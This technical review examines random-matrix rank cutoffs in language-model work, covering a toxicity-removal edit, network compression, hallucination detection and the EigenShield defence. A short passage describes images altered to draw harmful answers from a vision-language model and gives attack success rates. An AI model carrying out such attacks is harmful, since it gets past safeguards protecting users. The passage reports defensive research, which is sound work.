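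Step 3 also differs from ordinary centring, which would subtract the average row of $T$. That average is the typical difference between a toxic and a non-toxic sentence, so it is part of what the edit is meant to find. Keeping it also makes the method robust to labelling errors. Swapping the labels of a pair changes the sign of one row, which leaves $T^\top T$ and therefore the singular values and directions unchanged. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped half the labels, the edited model's toxicity rose only from 26.8 to 28.2 percent.

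The decomposition finds whatever differs most strongly between the two sentences, whether or not it is toxicity. The non-toxic sentences came from Wikipedia text and the toxic ones from a text-generation method, so differences in style could also add to the count.

### From ScreeNOT's count to the chosen rank

Uppaal and colleagues ran ScreeNOT separately on each layer, using 50 pairs and a rank bound of 10. They chose this bound because they expected the toxic information to be in the top few directions. ScreeNOT most often returned a rank of 2 or 3, and sometimes 4 or 5. They don't say which of their five models these ranks came from.

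They note that ScreeNOT "is not directly suited" to finding the rank of the toxic subspace because it minimizes a different loss. It is designed to find the best low-rank reconstruction of $T$, whereas the edit should reduce toxicity without damaging the model. They used the counts to narrow the range of ranks for a grid search and chose the final rank by cross-validation.

The search chose $r=2$ for GPT-2 medium, consistent with the counts ScreeNOT returned most often. For the other four models it chose $r=10$, which is the rank bound and twice ScreeNOT's largest count. If the counts also apply to these models, the best edit used a rank well above ScreeNOT's range. ScreeNOT could still have done its own task correctly, since removing extra directions could reduce toxicity even if keeping them would not improve a reconstruction.

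The project page by Uppaal and colleagues describes the choice differently. According to the page, they pass each direction through the model's output layer, read off the most likely words, and keep the directions whose words look toxic. Neither account gives the toxicity scores for the ranks they rejected.

### Are 50 pairs enough?

For GPT-2 medium, whose vectors have 1,024 entries, 50 pairs give a 50-by-1,024 matrix, which has only 50 singular values. ScreeNOT with $k=10$ replaces a fifth of them. The theorems require this share to shrink to zero as the matrix grows. In the main simulations by Donoho and colleagues, the share was 4 percent.

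White noise would cause few problems even at this size. The 11th and 21st singular values would be about 1.10 and 1.02, so imputation would put the noise edge at about 1.23, close to the true 1.22. The largest noise singular value would typically vary by only about 0.01 and would be far below the optimal threshold of 1.50.

But a count from 50 pairs could leave out directions that a count from 500, the number ProFS used for the edit, would include. In white noise, a direction is worth keeping with 50 pairs only if the root-mean-square size of the toxic signal along it is at least 4.9 times that of the noise. With 500 pairs, the requirement falls to 2.1 times.

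A more serious problem is that similar counts can come from a spectrum with no noise. Suppose that the 50 singular values fall smoothly as a power of their position, and run ScreeNOT with $k=10$:

| Singular values fall as | ScreeNOT's count |
|---|---|
| $i^{-0.25}$ | 2 |
| $i^{-0.4}$ | 3 |
| $i^{-0.5}$ | 4 |
| $i^{-0.6}$ | 4 |

These counts nearly match those from the toxicity data, although every direction here is signal and no gap separates strong directions from weak ones. As on the larger power-law spectrum described earlier, the rank bound largely determines the count. Counts of 2 to 5 could therefore come from a few toxic directions above a noise bulk or from a smooth decline in the singular values. Uppaal and colleagues don't publish the singular values or repeat the count with another bound, so readers can't tell which is the case.

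There is better evidence that the directions themselves are stable. Uppaal and colleagues compared the subspace from one set of 500 pairs with those from another 500 and from only 50, and found a very high overlap in both cases. A random matrix had almost none. Their theory also explains why the strongest directions should be the most reliable. If $P$ is the projection onto the estimated subspace and $P_*$ the projection onto the true one, then

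$$\lVert P-P_*\rVert\le\frac{C_r\lVert G\rVert}{\sigma_r},$$

where $C_r$ is a constant, $\lVert G\rVert$ is the largest singular value of the noise, and $\sigma_r$ is the weakest of the $r$ signal strengths. Each extra direction lowers $\sigma_r$, so the bound becomes weaker as the rank increases.

### Toxicity results and the missing test of rank

Uppaal and colleagues measured toxicity by giving the models prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations and scoring the output with an automatic classifier. They compared ProFS with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other. ProFS used 500 pairs and DPO used 2,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

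| Model | Directions removed | Toxicity before | After DPO | After ProFS | Perplexity before | After ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 2 | 48.0% | 36.4% | 26.8% | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 42.5% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 10 | 33.5% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10 | 46.5% | 45.3% | 43.5% | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 10 | 45.3% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 13.2 | 14.5 |

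ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in four of the five models, though the reduction in OPT was small. Average accuracy on seven standard tasks changed by less than one percentage point in each of the four larger models. The first training step of DPO changes GPT-2's weights in directions that overlap with the ProFS subspace far more than expected by chance.

These results support the edit, but they don't show whether the rank was well chosen. Uppaal and colleagues varied the number of pairs, the share of wrong labels and the layers they edited, but they report no experiment that varies only $r$. Such an experiment would show whether ScreeNOT's range contained the best value, and how much worse the edit would perform with one or two directions too many or too few.

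The nearest substitute is the experiment without step 3. Toxicity in GPT-2 fell to 9.9 percent, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the output became nonsense, because the edit had removed the direction for frequent words. Removing a single wrong direction can therefore ruin the model, even if the number of directions is right.

Uppaal and colleagues warn that edits of this kind are highly sensitive to the choice of singular vectors. On their project page, they add that removing too few leaves some toxicity and removing too many can harm useful abilities, but they give no figures for either error there. They also report that a broader set of preferences about harmless behaviour required a higher rank than toxicity did. On those preferences, a judge model chose the edited Mistral's responses over the original's 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.1 percent for DPO.

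### Compressing a network at the Marchenko–Pastur edge

Compression provides a more direct test, because the cutoff determines how wide the new layers are. Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *RMT-KD*, introduced the layer-by-layer method behind the BERT-base compression result in the section on noise. They train a network until its accuracy passes a set level, run a tenth of the training data through it, and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the activation covariance for one layer. With $d$ neurons and $n$ samples, they keep the eigenvectors for which

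$$\lambda_i>\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2.$$

This is the bulk edge for white noise of variance $\sigma^2$, written for eigenvalues instead of singular values. The method first estimates $\sigma^2$ as the median eigenvalue, then adjusts that estimate to bring the Marchenko–Pastur curve closer to the histogram of eigenvalues.

A fixed linear layer then projects the activations onto the eigenvectors that passed the threshold, and the following layers shrink to match. The retraining step, called self-distillation, uses both the correct answers and the previous network's outputs.

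Ettori and colleagues tested three networks, which they trained from scratch. Two were language networks with the architectures of BERT-base and a smaller version, BERT-tiny, and the third was ResNet-50, an image classifier. The last column shows the rival method that removed the most parameters:

| Network | Parameters removed | Change in accuracy | Rival with the largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
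| BERT-base | 80.9% | +1.8% | BERT-of-Theseus: 48.3% removed, +0.6% |
| BERT-tiny | 58.8% | +1.4% | DistilBERT: 54.8% removed, +0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 47.7% | +0.7% | CRD: 45.4% removed, +0.6% |

The paper reports accuracy inconsistently. The abstract gives a reduction of up to 80 percent "with only 2% accuracy loss", while the table shows an accuracy gain for every network. The text puts accuracy within 2 to 3 percentage points of the original, with improvements in some cases. The abstract may describe the worst individual result, since the table averages the BERT figures over three tasks, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

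Ettori's two 2026 theses, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* and *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, report the same experiments, so they are not independent confirmation. The first also contradicts itself about BERT-tiny, whose accuracy drops slightly according to the text but again rises by 1.4 percent according to the table. The large reductions in size are consistent across all three documents, but the evidence that compression improves accuracy is weaker.

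### How the starting quantile controls the cut

Starting from a quantile above the median raises the edge and removes more directions. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* describes what happened when Ettori varied this setting from 0 to 100 percent:

| Starting quantile | Parameters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Less than 30% | Essentially unchanged |
| 40–50% | 60–80% | Within 1 to 2 points of the original |
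| Above 60% | Up to about 90% | Steep decline |

The large effect of the starting point suggests that the fit to the histogram is too loose to determine the noise variance. If it did, the adjustment would reach nearly the same answer from any starting point. The fit may be loose because the method compares the curve with the histogram only between the two edges, and both edges move with $\sigma^2$. A poor estimate can then fit the part of the spectrum between its own edges fairly well.

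The starting quantile can also create an apparent signal. With 768 neurons and 100,000 tokens, the edge is only 1.18 times $\sigma^2$. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-0.8}$, with no separate noise bulk. Starting at the median without further adjustment would keep about 41 percent of the directions, and starting at the 70th percentile about 24 percent. On such a spectrum, the choice of quantile sets the share of directions kept.

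Ettori and colleagues' spectra make this a realistic concern. In BERT-base's embedding block, most eigenvalues were near zero and only a few were above the edge. Deeper layers had broader spectra that fell more smoothly, with a larger fraction of eigenvalues above the edge. Ettori and colleagues interpret this as a build-up of useful information, which may be right, but a white-noise edge is least justified when the spectrum declines smoothly. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* also notes that the Marchenko–Pastur assumptions may not hold for every architecture and training method.

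The quantile experiment shows that compression has a useful range, and that accuracy eventually collapses if the cut is too deep. Almost any method that removes directions in order of variance would show the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't show that the best cut is at the edge of a noise bulk.

### What the compression comparison leaves out

The table's comparison with rival methods also doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff, because the methods use different training procedures and produce networks with different architectures and numbers of parameters. RMT-KD could do better because of its cutoff, its self-distillation or its gradual schedule.

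A fair test would keep the training the same and choose the widths by another rule. For a single layer, the directions that pass the edge are the top principal components, so PCA with the same number of components would give the same projection. Random-matrix theory contributes only that number. Its possible advantage over simpler rules is in how it divides the total reduction among layers.

One could test the Marchenko–Pastur cutoff by comparing RMT-KD with a network of the same total size that keeps an equal share of directions, or a fixed share of the variance, in every layer. Higher accuracy for RMT-KD would be evidence for the cutoff, but Ettori and colleagues report no such comparison. Projecting onto the same number of random directions would instead test whether high-variance directions are better to keep.

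The BERT-base network had 139 million parameters and learned only to classify sentences, so its large reduction may not carry over to a language model that has to predict all kinds of text. The experiments did not include such a model.

### Using the law to detect hallucinations

A system can also use the Marchenko–Pastur law without a cutoff. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) aims to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements, while a model is writing. It collects the activations of several layers over a short window of recent tokens, computes their singular values, and summarizes them in 22 numbers. These include the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them, the entropy, and two measures of distance from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. A small recurrent network uses these numbers to estimate, as the text grows, whether the answer is reliable.

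Ettori and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. For hallucinations, AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 across seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. On LLaMa-7B it was 0.89, slightly above the best competing method's 0.87. For questions from an unfamiliar domain, AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.96.

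The data make the hallucination result harder to interpret. The researchers obtained hallucinated answers by pairing passages with unrelated questions, and factual answers by pairing passages with their own questions. The detector may therefore have partly learned to recognize when a question doesn't match its passage.

None of these results tests a rank threshold, because EigenTrack never counts directions above an edge. The closest experiment trained detectors on every set of three features. On LLaMa-7B, the best set reached an AUROC of 0.79 and the worst 0.70. The most useful features included distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law, the largest eigenvalues and the gaps between those eigenvalues, but the experiment doesn't separate their contributions.

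A distance from the law can be useful even if the law describes noise in activations poorly, as long as the distance changes when the model becomes unreliable. Ettori and colleagues make the stronger claim that layer normalization leaves activations with a mean near zero and only weak correlations between neurons. But layer normalization works within each token's vector, so it doesn't remove the average vector across tokens or make neurons independent. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use a variant that doesn't subtract a mean.

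The paper also misstates the detection limit as $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt c)$, where $c$ is the ratio of dimensions to samples. The variance a signal adds to the noise only has to exceed $\sigma^2\sqrt c$. The error doesn't affect the reported performance, because the detector doesn't use the limit, but a rank estimate based on the formula would set the limit too high.

### Filtering attacks on vision-language models

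*EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2025) uses the edge to select directions, but makes the final choice with a second rule. It defends models that take both images and text against images that an attacker has altered to draw out harmful answers. The defence projects the image's embedding, the vector that represents it in the model, onto a subspace meant to contain the image's real content.

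Darabi and colleagues first select the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie above the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. For each one, they train small networks on different parts of a validation set and measure how consistently these networks reconstruct image features. They then use the smallest eigenvalue among the most consistent eigenvectors as the cutoff for new images, so they keep any eigenvector with a larger eigenvalue, even if it scored poorly on consistency.

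The defence reduced the success rate of attacks on the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B from 81.6 to 19.2 percent in one test, compared with 24.7 percent for the best competing defence. In another test using a standard set of harmful requests, it reduced the rate from 65.7 to 24.4 percent.

The researchers also varied the share of preselected directions that pass the consistency test, from 50 to 90 percent, and chose 75 percent. Attacks generally succeeded less often as this share increased. At 100 percent, the consistency test would reject nothing and the Marchenko–Pastur edge alone would set the cutoff. The researchers did not include this direct test of the edge, and they reported no results for a version that replaces the edge with a fixed number of directions.

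### What researchers use instead

Recent work on related problems often measures rank without a noise model or chooses a cutoff by training. For example, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) computes Roy and Vetterli's entropy effective rank for each batch of tokens and averages the results. The value can't exceed the number of tokens in a batch, so results from different batch sizes may not be comparable.

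*STAR-KV* (2026) learns the thresholds it uses to compress the weight matrices that produce attention keys and values, which a model stores while it generates text. A hard threshold is difficult to adjust during training because of its sudden jump, so *STAR-KV* uses a smooth curve and learns separate thresholds for the keys and values in each block. These thresholds reflect how useful a direction is for the model's task, so they can keep a weak but useful direction, but they don't estimate how many directions are distinguishable from noise.

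The recent work closest to a noise-based cutoff is *How Many Ranks Does a Token Need?* (2026), which studies LoRA adapters. These are small additions to a model's weights that have the form $BA$, where $A$ has only a few rows. For a token with input vector $x$, each entry of $Ax$ controls one rank-one component of the adapter. The method derives a threshold from a model of the noise and switches off the components whose entries are below it. The token's rank is the number of components left on, so it can vary between tokens.

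ScreeNOT counts the singular values of a whole activation matrix that exceed a single cutoff, while the adapter method counts the components it selects for each token from a set fixed by training.

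## How can a rank estimate be checked on a real layer?

A single rank estimate may reflect the rank bound, the choice of text, or a wrong noise model rather than the layer itself. A researcher can tell these apart by varying the settings, adding directions of known strength, predicting held-out data, and removing directions from the activations while the model runs.

### Recording the matrix and plotting its spectrum

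The first step is to record the choices that affect the rank estimate. The numbers of inputs $n$ and neurons $p$ set the width of the noise bulk. Leaving the mean in the activations adds a direction, and including the first token of each text can add another. The number of documents matters as well as the number of tokens, because a few long documents can give a different spectrum from many short ones.

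The next step is to plot all the singular values twice, as a histogram and on logarithmic axes. A noise bulk appears in the histogram as a band with a clear upper edge. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes and has no edge, so if the whole spectrum is straight, counting values above a cutoff is not very useful.

### Varying the rank bound and the number of inputs

If there is a real bulk edge, ScreeNOT should find it with any reasonable rank bound $k$. In the six-direction example, the count should stay at 3 as $k$ doubles from 10 to 20 to 40. On the noiseless power law described earlier, the count roughly doubles whenever $k$ does. Running ScreeNOT with three or four bounds takes almost no extra computation, because they all use the same SVD.

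The count should also settle as the number of inputs grows. In the six-direction example, the theory predicts a count of 2 with 1,000 inputs and 3 with 4,000 or 64,000. With 2,000 inputs, the third direction is so close to the cutoff that the count could be 2 or 3. Chun and colleagues describe subsampling the data and looking for a plateau as a common workaround for measures that depend on sample size. Wang and colleagues checked that their 10 million vectors were enough for reproducible spectra.

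An estimate that levels off as $n$ grows is weaker evidence than one that levels off as $k$ grows, because with $k$ fixed at 50, ScreeNOT would keep about 21 directions of the power law however many inputs the researcher collected. The added inputs should also come from new documents, since more tokens from the same documents mostly repeat the same topics.

### Planting directions of known strength

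A planted-signal test adds a direction to the activation matrix and checks whether the method finds it. The theory that Donoho and colleagues use predicts the result for any noise spectrum, not only white noise:

1. Replace the top $k$ singular values with imputed ones, as in ScreeNOT, and compute the function $D(y)$ from the result.
2. Find the detection limit, $1/\sqrt{D}$ just above the bulk edge. For each strength $x$ above it, solve $D(y)=1/x^2$ for the singular value $y$ that the planted direction should produce.
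3. Draw random unit vectors $a$ over inputs and $b$ over neurons, and add $x\,ab^\top$ to the original matrix.
4. Repeat the SVD and the count. Record where the new singular value lands and how well its singular vectors match $a$ and $b$. The product of the two cosines should be about $-2D(y)^{3/2}/D'(y)$.
5. Repeat with other random vectors and strengths.

The estimated rank should be compared with the number of directions the method is predicted to recover, rather than the number planted. Suppose a researcher plants four directions with strengths 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in white noise with $\gamma=0.25$. Three should be visible above the bulk, but the denoising threshold should keep only two, because it removes directions with strengths below 1.30.

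*Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (Owen and Wang, 2015) tested counting methods on simulated data in a similar way. Each of its 180 designs contained eight directions. One was undetectable, and between one and six were "harmful", meaning strong enough to detect but too noisy to improve the reconstruction. A method that detected more of the harmful directions would recover the signal less accurately.

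The test checks whether the matrix is large enough for the formulas, whether $k$ is suitable, and whether the code is correct. Passing it doesn't show that the bulk is noise, because the prediction only requires the planted direction to be random relative to the rest of the matrix. The prediction would also hold for a direction planted in the noiseless power law.

The check is more informative with realistic directions, such as a single neuron, the difference between the averages of two groups of inputs, or a direction active on only a few tokens. If the method recovers these at different strengths than random directions, the assumption that signal directions are random is causing errors in that layer.

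### Predicting a held-out block

Ordinary cross-validation, which fits a model to some of the inputs and tests it on the others, doesn't work for choosing a rank. Testing how well the top $j$ directions reconstruct a new activation vector requires projecting that vector onto them, and adding a direction never increases the reconstruction error.

Bi-cross-validation avoids this by holding out neurons as well as inputs. Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, divide the matrix into four blocks:

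$$Y=\begin{pmatrix}Y_{00}&Y_{01}\\Y_{10}&Y_{11}\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat Y_{00}=Y_{01}\bigl(Y_{11}^{(j)}\bigr)^{+}Y_{10}.$$

$Y_{00}$ contains the held-out inputs and held-out neurons. $Y_{11}^{(j)}$ keeps the $j$ largest singular components of the opposite block, $Y_{11}$. The plus sign means the pseudoinverse, which inverts those components and ignores the rest. The prediction uses the other neurons to estimate how much of each direction a held-out input has, and the other inputs to estimate how each direction affects the held-out neurons. Without noise, the prediction is exact when $j$ is the true rank and $Y_{11}$ has that rank too. The researcher repeats this for different blocks and picks the $j$ with the lowest total squared error.

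The size of the held-out block affects the answer. Let $\rho$ be the share of the matrix's entries that are in $Y_{11}$. For white noise, putting the earlier formulas for $y$ and the cosines into the expected error shows that including a direction of strength $x$ helps only if

$$x^4>\frac{2\gamma}{\rho}.$$

In the six-direction example, this gives:

| Held out | $\rho$ | Weakest strength kept | Directions kept |
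|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of inputs and of neurons | 0.81 | 0.89 | 5 |
| A third of each | 0.44 | 1.03 | 3 |
| Half of each | 0.25 | 1.19 | 3 |
| 79% of inputs and 16.5% of neurons | 0.17 | 1.30 | 3 |

The last row follows Perry's rule, which Owen and Wang use to make the cutoff match the denoising threshold. For a square matrix, the rule sets $\rho$ at about 22 percent, so roughly half the rows and half the columns are held out.

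Owen and Perry's simulations show how much the number of held-out rows and columns can matter. In one case, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix had 50 equal directions with $x^2=2$, which were detectable, but keeping any of them raised the squared error. Holding out 200 rows and 200 columns at a time puts the cutoff at $x^2=1.77$, and the method kept 42.6 directions on average. Holding out 500 of each puts the cutoff at 2.83, and the method kept none. Holding out 500 gave the lowest possible error for all 60 matrices of this size. Owen and Perry recommend dividing the rows and columns each into two or three groups.

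Owen and Wang adapted the method to noise that is stronger in some variables than in others. With moderately uneven noise, it chose the best possible rank in 75 percent of trials at their larger matrix sizes and in 28 percent at the smaller ones. Both were the highest rates among the six methods they compared, which included parallel analysis.

The error curve doesn't always have a clear minimum. In data on the activity of 44,928 gene probes in 133 kidney samples, Owen and Perry found that the error dropped quickly and then became almost flat, with its lowest point at rank 41. They suspect that the data contain many features. An activation matrix with a long tail of weak features could produce the same flat curve, and reporting a range of ranks would then be more honest than reporting only the rank with the lowest error.

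### Why neighbouring tokens break the test

Bi-cross-validation requires the noise in the held-out block to be independent of the noise in the other three. Then any prediction built from noise adds to the expected error, which penalizes a rank that is too high. The penalty can be small. In a 4,000-by-1,000 matrix of pure noise, with half the rows and half the columns held out, fitting one unnecessary direction raises the error by about 0.02 percent.

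Neighbouring tokens from one document are not independent. They share a topic and much of their context, so whatever the researcher calls noise is likely to be similar across them. If one token is held out and its neighbour is not, the neighbour's activations help predict the held-out noise, which makes extra directions look useful. If every held-out token has an exact copy among the other tokens, and $Y_{11}$ has at least as many neurons as tokens, the full-rank prediction reproduces the held-out noise perfectly.

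The remedy is to hold out whole documents. The test then doesn't count directions that occur only in the held-out documents, because it can't predict them. Owen and Perry similarly warn that the method may underestimate the rank when the data contain many small clusters of nearly identical rows.

Correlation between neurons is harder to fix. In the groups-of-five example, which has no signal, a held-out neuron usually has other members of its group among the remaining neurons, so bi-cross-validation would keep close to 200 directions, as parallel analysis does. ScreeNOT with $k=50$ keeps none. Holding out whole groups would solve this, but nobody knows the groups in a real layer. A disagreement between bi-cross-validation and ScreeNOT may therefore come from correlated noise rather than a mistake in the cutoff.

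### Repeated inputs and split data

Neuroscientists use cross-validated PCA when they have two recordings of the same stimuli. They find the principal directions $v_i$ in the first recording, $Y^{(1)}$, and then multiply the scores from both:

$$\hat\lambda_i=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\bigl(Y^{(1)}v_i\bigr)_t\bigl(Y^{(2)}v_i\bigr)_t.$$

Noise that is independent between the recordings contributes about zero on average, so $\hat\lambda_i$ estimates the variance of the signal alone. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) used this method to obtain the power law it reports for mice. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* develops other estimators for the same problem, which it considers a major statistical challenge when there are more neurons than trials.

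A network produces the same activations each time it runs on the same text, so cross-validated PCA on repeated text would count everything as signal. A researcher can instead pair different texts that share the property of interest, such as two toxic sentences on unrelated topics. Whatever the texts don't share is treated as noise. This makes the definition of noise explicit, but the unshared parts must be independent, so the two sentences shouldn't come from the same document.

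Another option is to compare two networks. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* measures the covariance between different people's responses to the same images. The equivalent for a language model would be to train it twice from different random starting weights and measure which directions the two versions share.

A simpler but weaker check is to split the inputs into two sets, find the directions in one, and measure the variance along them in the other. For white noise with 4,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the variance along the noise directions ranges from 0.25 to 2.25 in the first set but is close to 1 in the second. In the six-direction example, the fourth and fifth directions would have variances of about 1.60 and 1.38 in the second set, clearly above the noise level of about 1. Correlated noise has high variance along the same directions in both sets, so this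 check can't distinguish it from signal.

### Removing directions from the running model

A functional test changes the activations while the model runs and measures how much worse the model predicts text. In the test by Wang and colleagues described earlier, recovering almost all of the model's performance required 96.9 percent of the residual stream's dimensions. This suggests that a cutoff at a low rank there would discard directions the model uses.

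To test a cutoff, a researcher can set the activations along all the directions below it to their averages. The change in loss needs comparisons, because removing almost anything does some damage:

- Remove the same number of random directions. These usually hold more variance than the directions below the cutoff, so it is also worth comparing random directions that hold the same total variance.
- Choose the same number of directions by variance from other parts of the spectrum, for example 200 just below the cutoff, 200 just above it and the 200 weakest.
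- Move the cutoff. If it marks the end of the useful directions, the loss should rise quickly when the cutoff moves up and hardly change when it moves down.

Within one layer, the top principal components can't serve as a comparison because they are the retained directions. However, the equal-share comparison suggested earlier for RMT-KD can also be used here across several layers.

Swapping tests the noise model more directly than removal. The researcher keeps the part of each token's activation above the cutoff and replaces the part below it with the corresponding part from a random token in another document. If the part below the cutoff is noise, independent of the signal and across tokens, the swap doesn't change the statistics of the activations, and the average loss should stay the same. A large increase in loss shows that this part carries information specific to each token. Removal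 can't show this as clearly because it also takes away variance that later layers may depend on.

A direction with little variance can still matter because later layers may amplify it. Suppose a later neuron computes $0.1a+10b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent activations with standard deviations of 5 and 0.1. The direction $b$ has 0.04 percent of the activation variance but accounts for 80 percent of the output variance.

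A rare feature might have a value of 10 along some direction on one token in 10,000 and zero elsewhere. The variance along that direction is only 0.01, and removing it could ruin the prediction for that token while barely changing the average loss. A researcher who cares about a particular behaviour should therefore measure the loss on text where it occurs.

### A score for thresholds on weight matrices

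Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, propose a score for comparing cutoffs. They treat a trained weight matrix as a low-rank signal plus white noise. After estimating the noise level, they use the white-noise formulas to estimate the squared cosine $c_i^2$ between each retained singular vector and the true one. The score is a weighted average,

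$$\frac{\sum_i c_i^2\,(y_i-\tau)}{\sum_i (y_i-\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is the cutoff and the sums run over the singular values above it. The cutoff is the bulk edge plus a small Tracy–Widom correction.

They compared two ways of estimating the noise level in three small image classifiers. One matches the middle 60 percent of the singular values to the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the other fits the law to a smoothed histogram. The resulting counts were usually similar, though in one layer they were 226 and 260. The scores were nearly always close. In a version of the classifier LeNet, both cutoffs gave 76.3 percent accuracy, and choosing the higher-scoring cutoff for each layer gave 76.4 percent.

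Nishikawa and colleagues also varied the number of singular values they kept in one layer of each network, from a single value up to 20 percent of the total. The score's average correlation with accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.93. This is weaker evidence for the score than it seems, because accuracy tends to rise as more singular values are kept, so any score that rises with the number kept would also correlate with accuracy.

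The score also depends on the noise estimate it is supposed to help evaluate. In one LeNet layer, both methods kept the same 28 singular values, so the compressed matrices were identical, but the scores were 0.885 and 0.840.

With the noise level held fixed, the score can also rise when useful directions are left out, because stronger directions have higher cosines and the score has no penalty for omissions. In the six-direction example, the score is 0.981 for the five directions above the bulk edge, 0.991 for the three above the denoising threshold, and 0.997 for the strongest alone. But keeping only the strongest raises the squared-error loss from 6.45 to 9.68.

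The estimated cosines would be useful for activations because they measure how reliable each retained direction is. The white-noise formulas are harder to justify for activations, but the formula with $D(y)$ from the planted-signal test allows correlated noise. It gives only the product of the cosines for the input and neuron vectors.

A researcher can also check the cosines without relying on the formulas, by computing the singular vectors from two separate sets of documents. If the noise is white, the errors in the two sets are unrelated, so the cosine between the two estimates of a direction should be about $c_i^2$. With 4,000 inputs in each set, this cosine would be 0.93 for the second of the six directions and 0.60 for the fourth. If the noise is correlated, the two estimates can agree because they share some of the same errors, as can happen with the variances from split data.

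### What to report beside a rank estimate

- The layer, $n$, $p$, the number of documents, and the rules for centring and for leaving out tokens
- All the singular values, so that others can apply a different cutoff
- The method, its noise assumption, and whether the count is meant to estimate the true rank, the detectable directions or the directions worth keeping for denoising
- The counts for several values of $k$ and $n$
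- The strengths at which the method recovered planted directions, next to the predicted ones
- The result of a held-out test, with the size of the held-out block and whether it kept documents together
- The change in loss from removing or swapping the directions below the cutoff, with the same measurement for random directions
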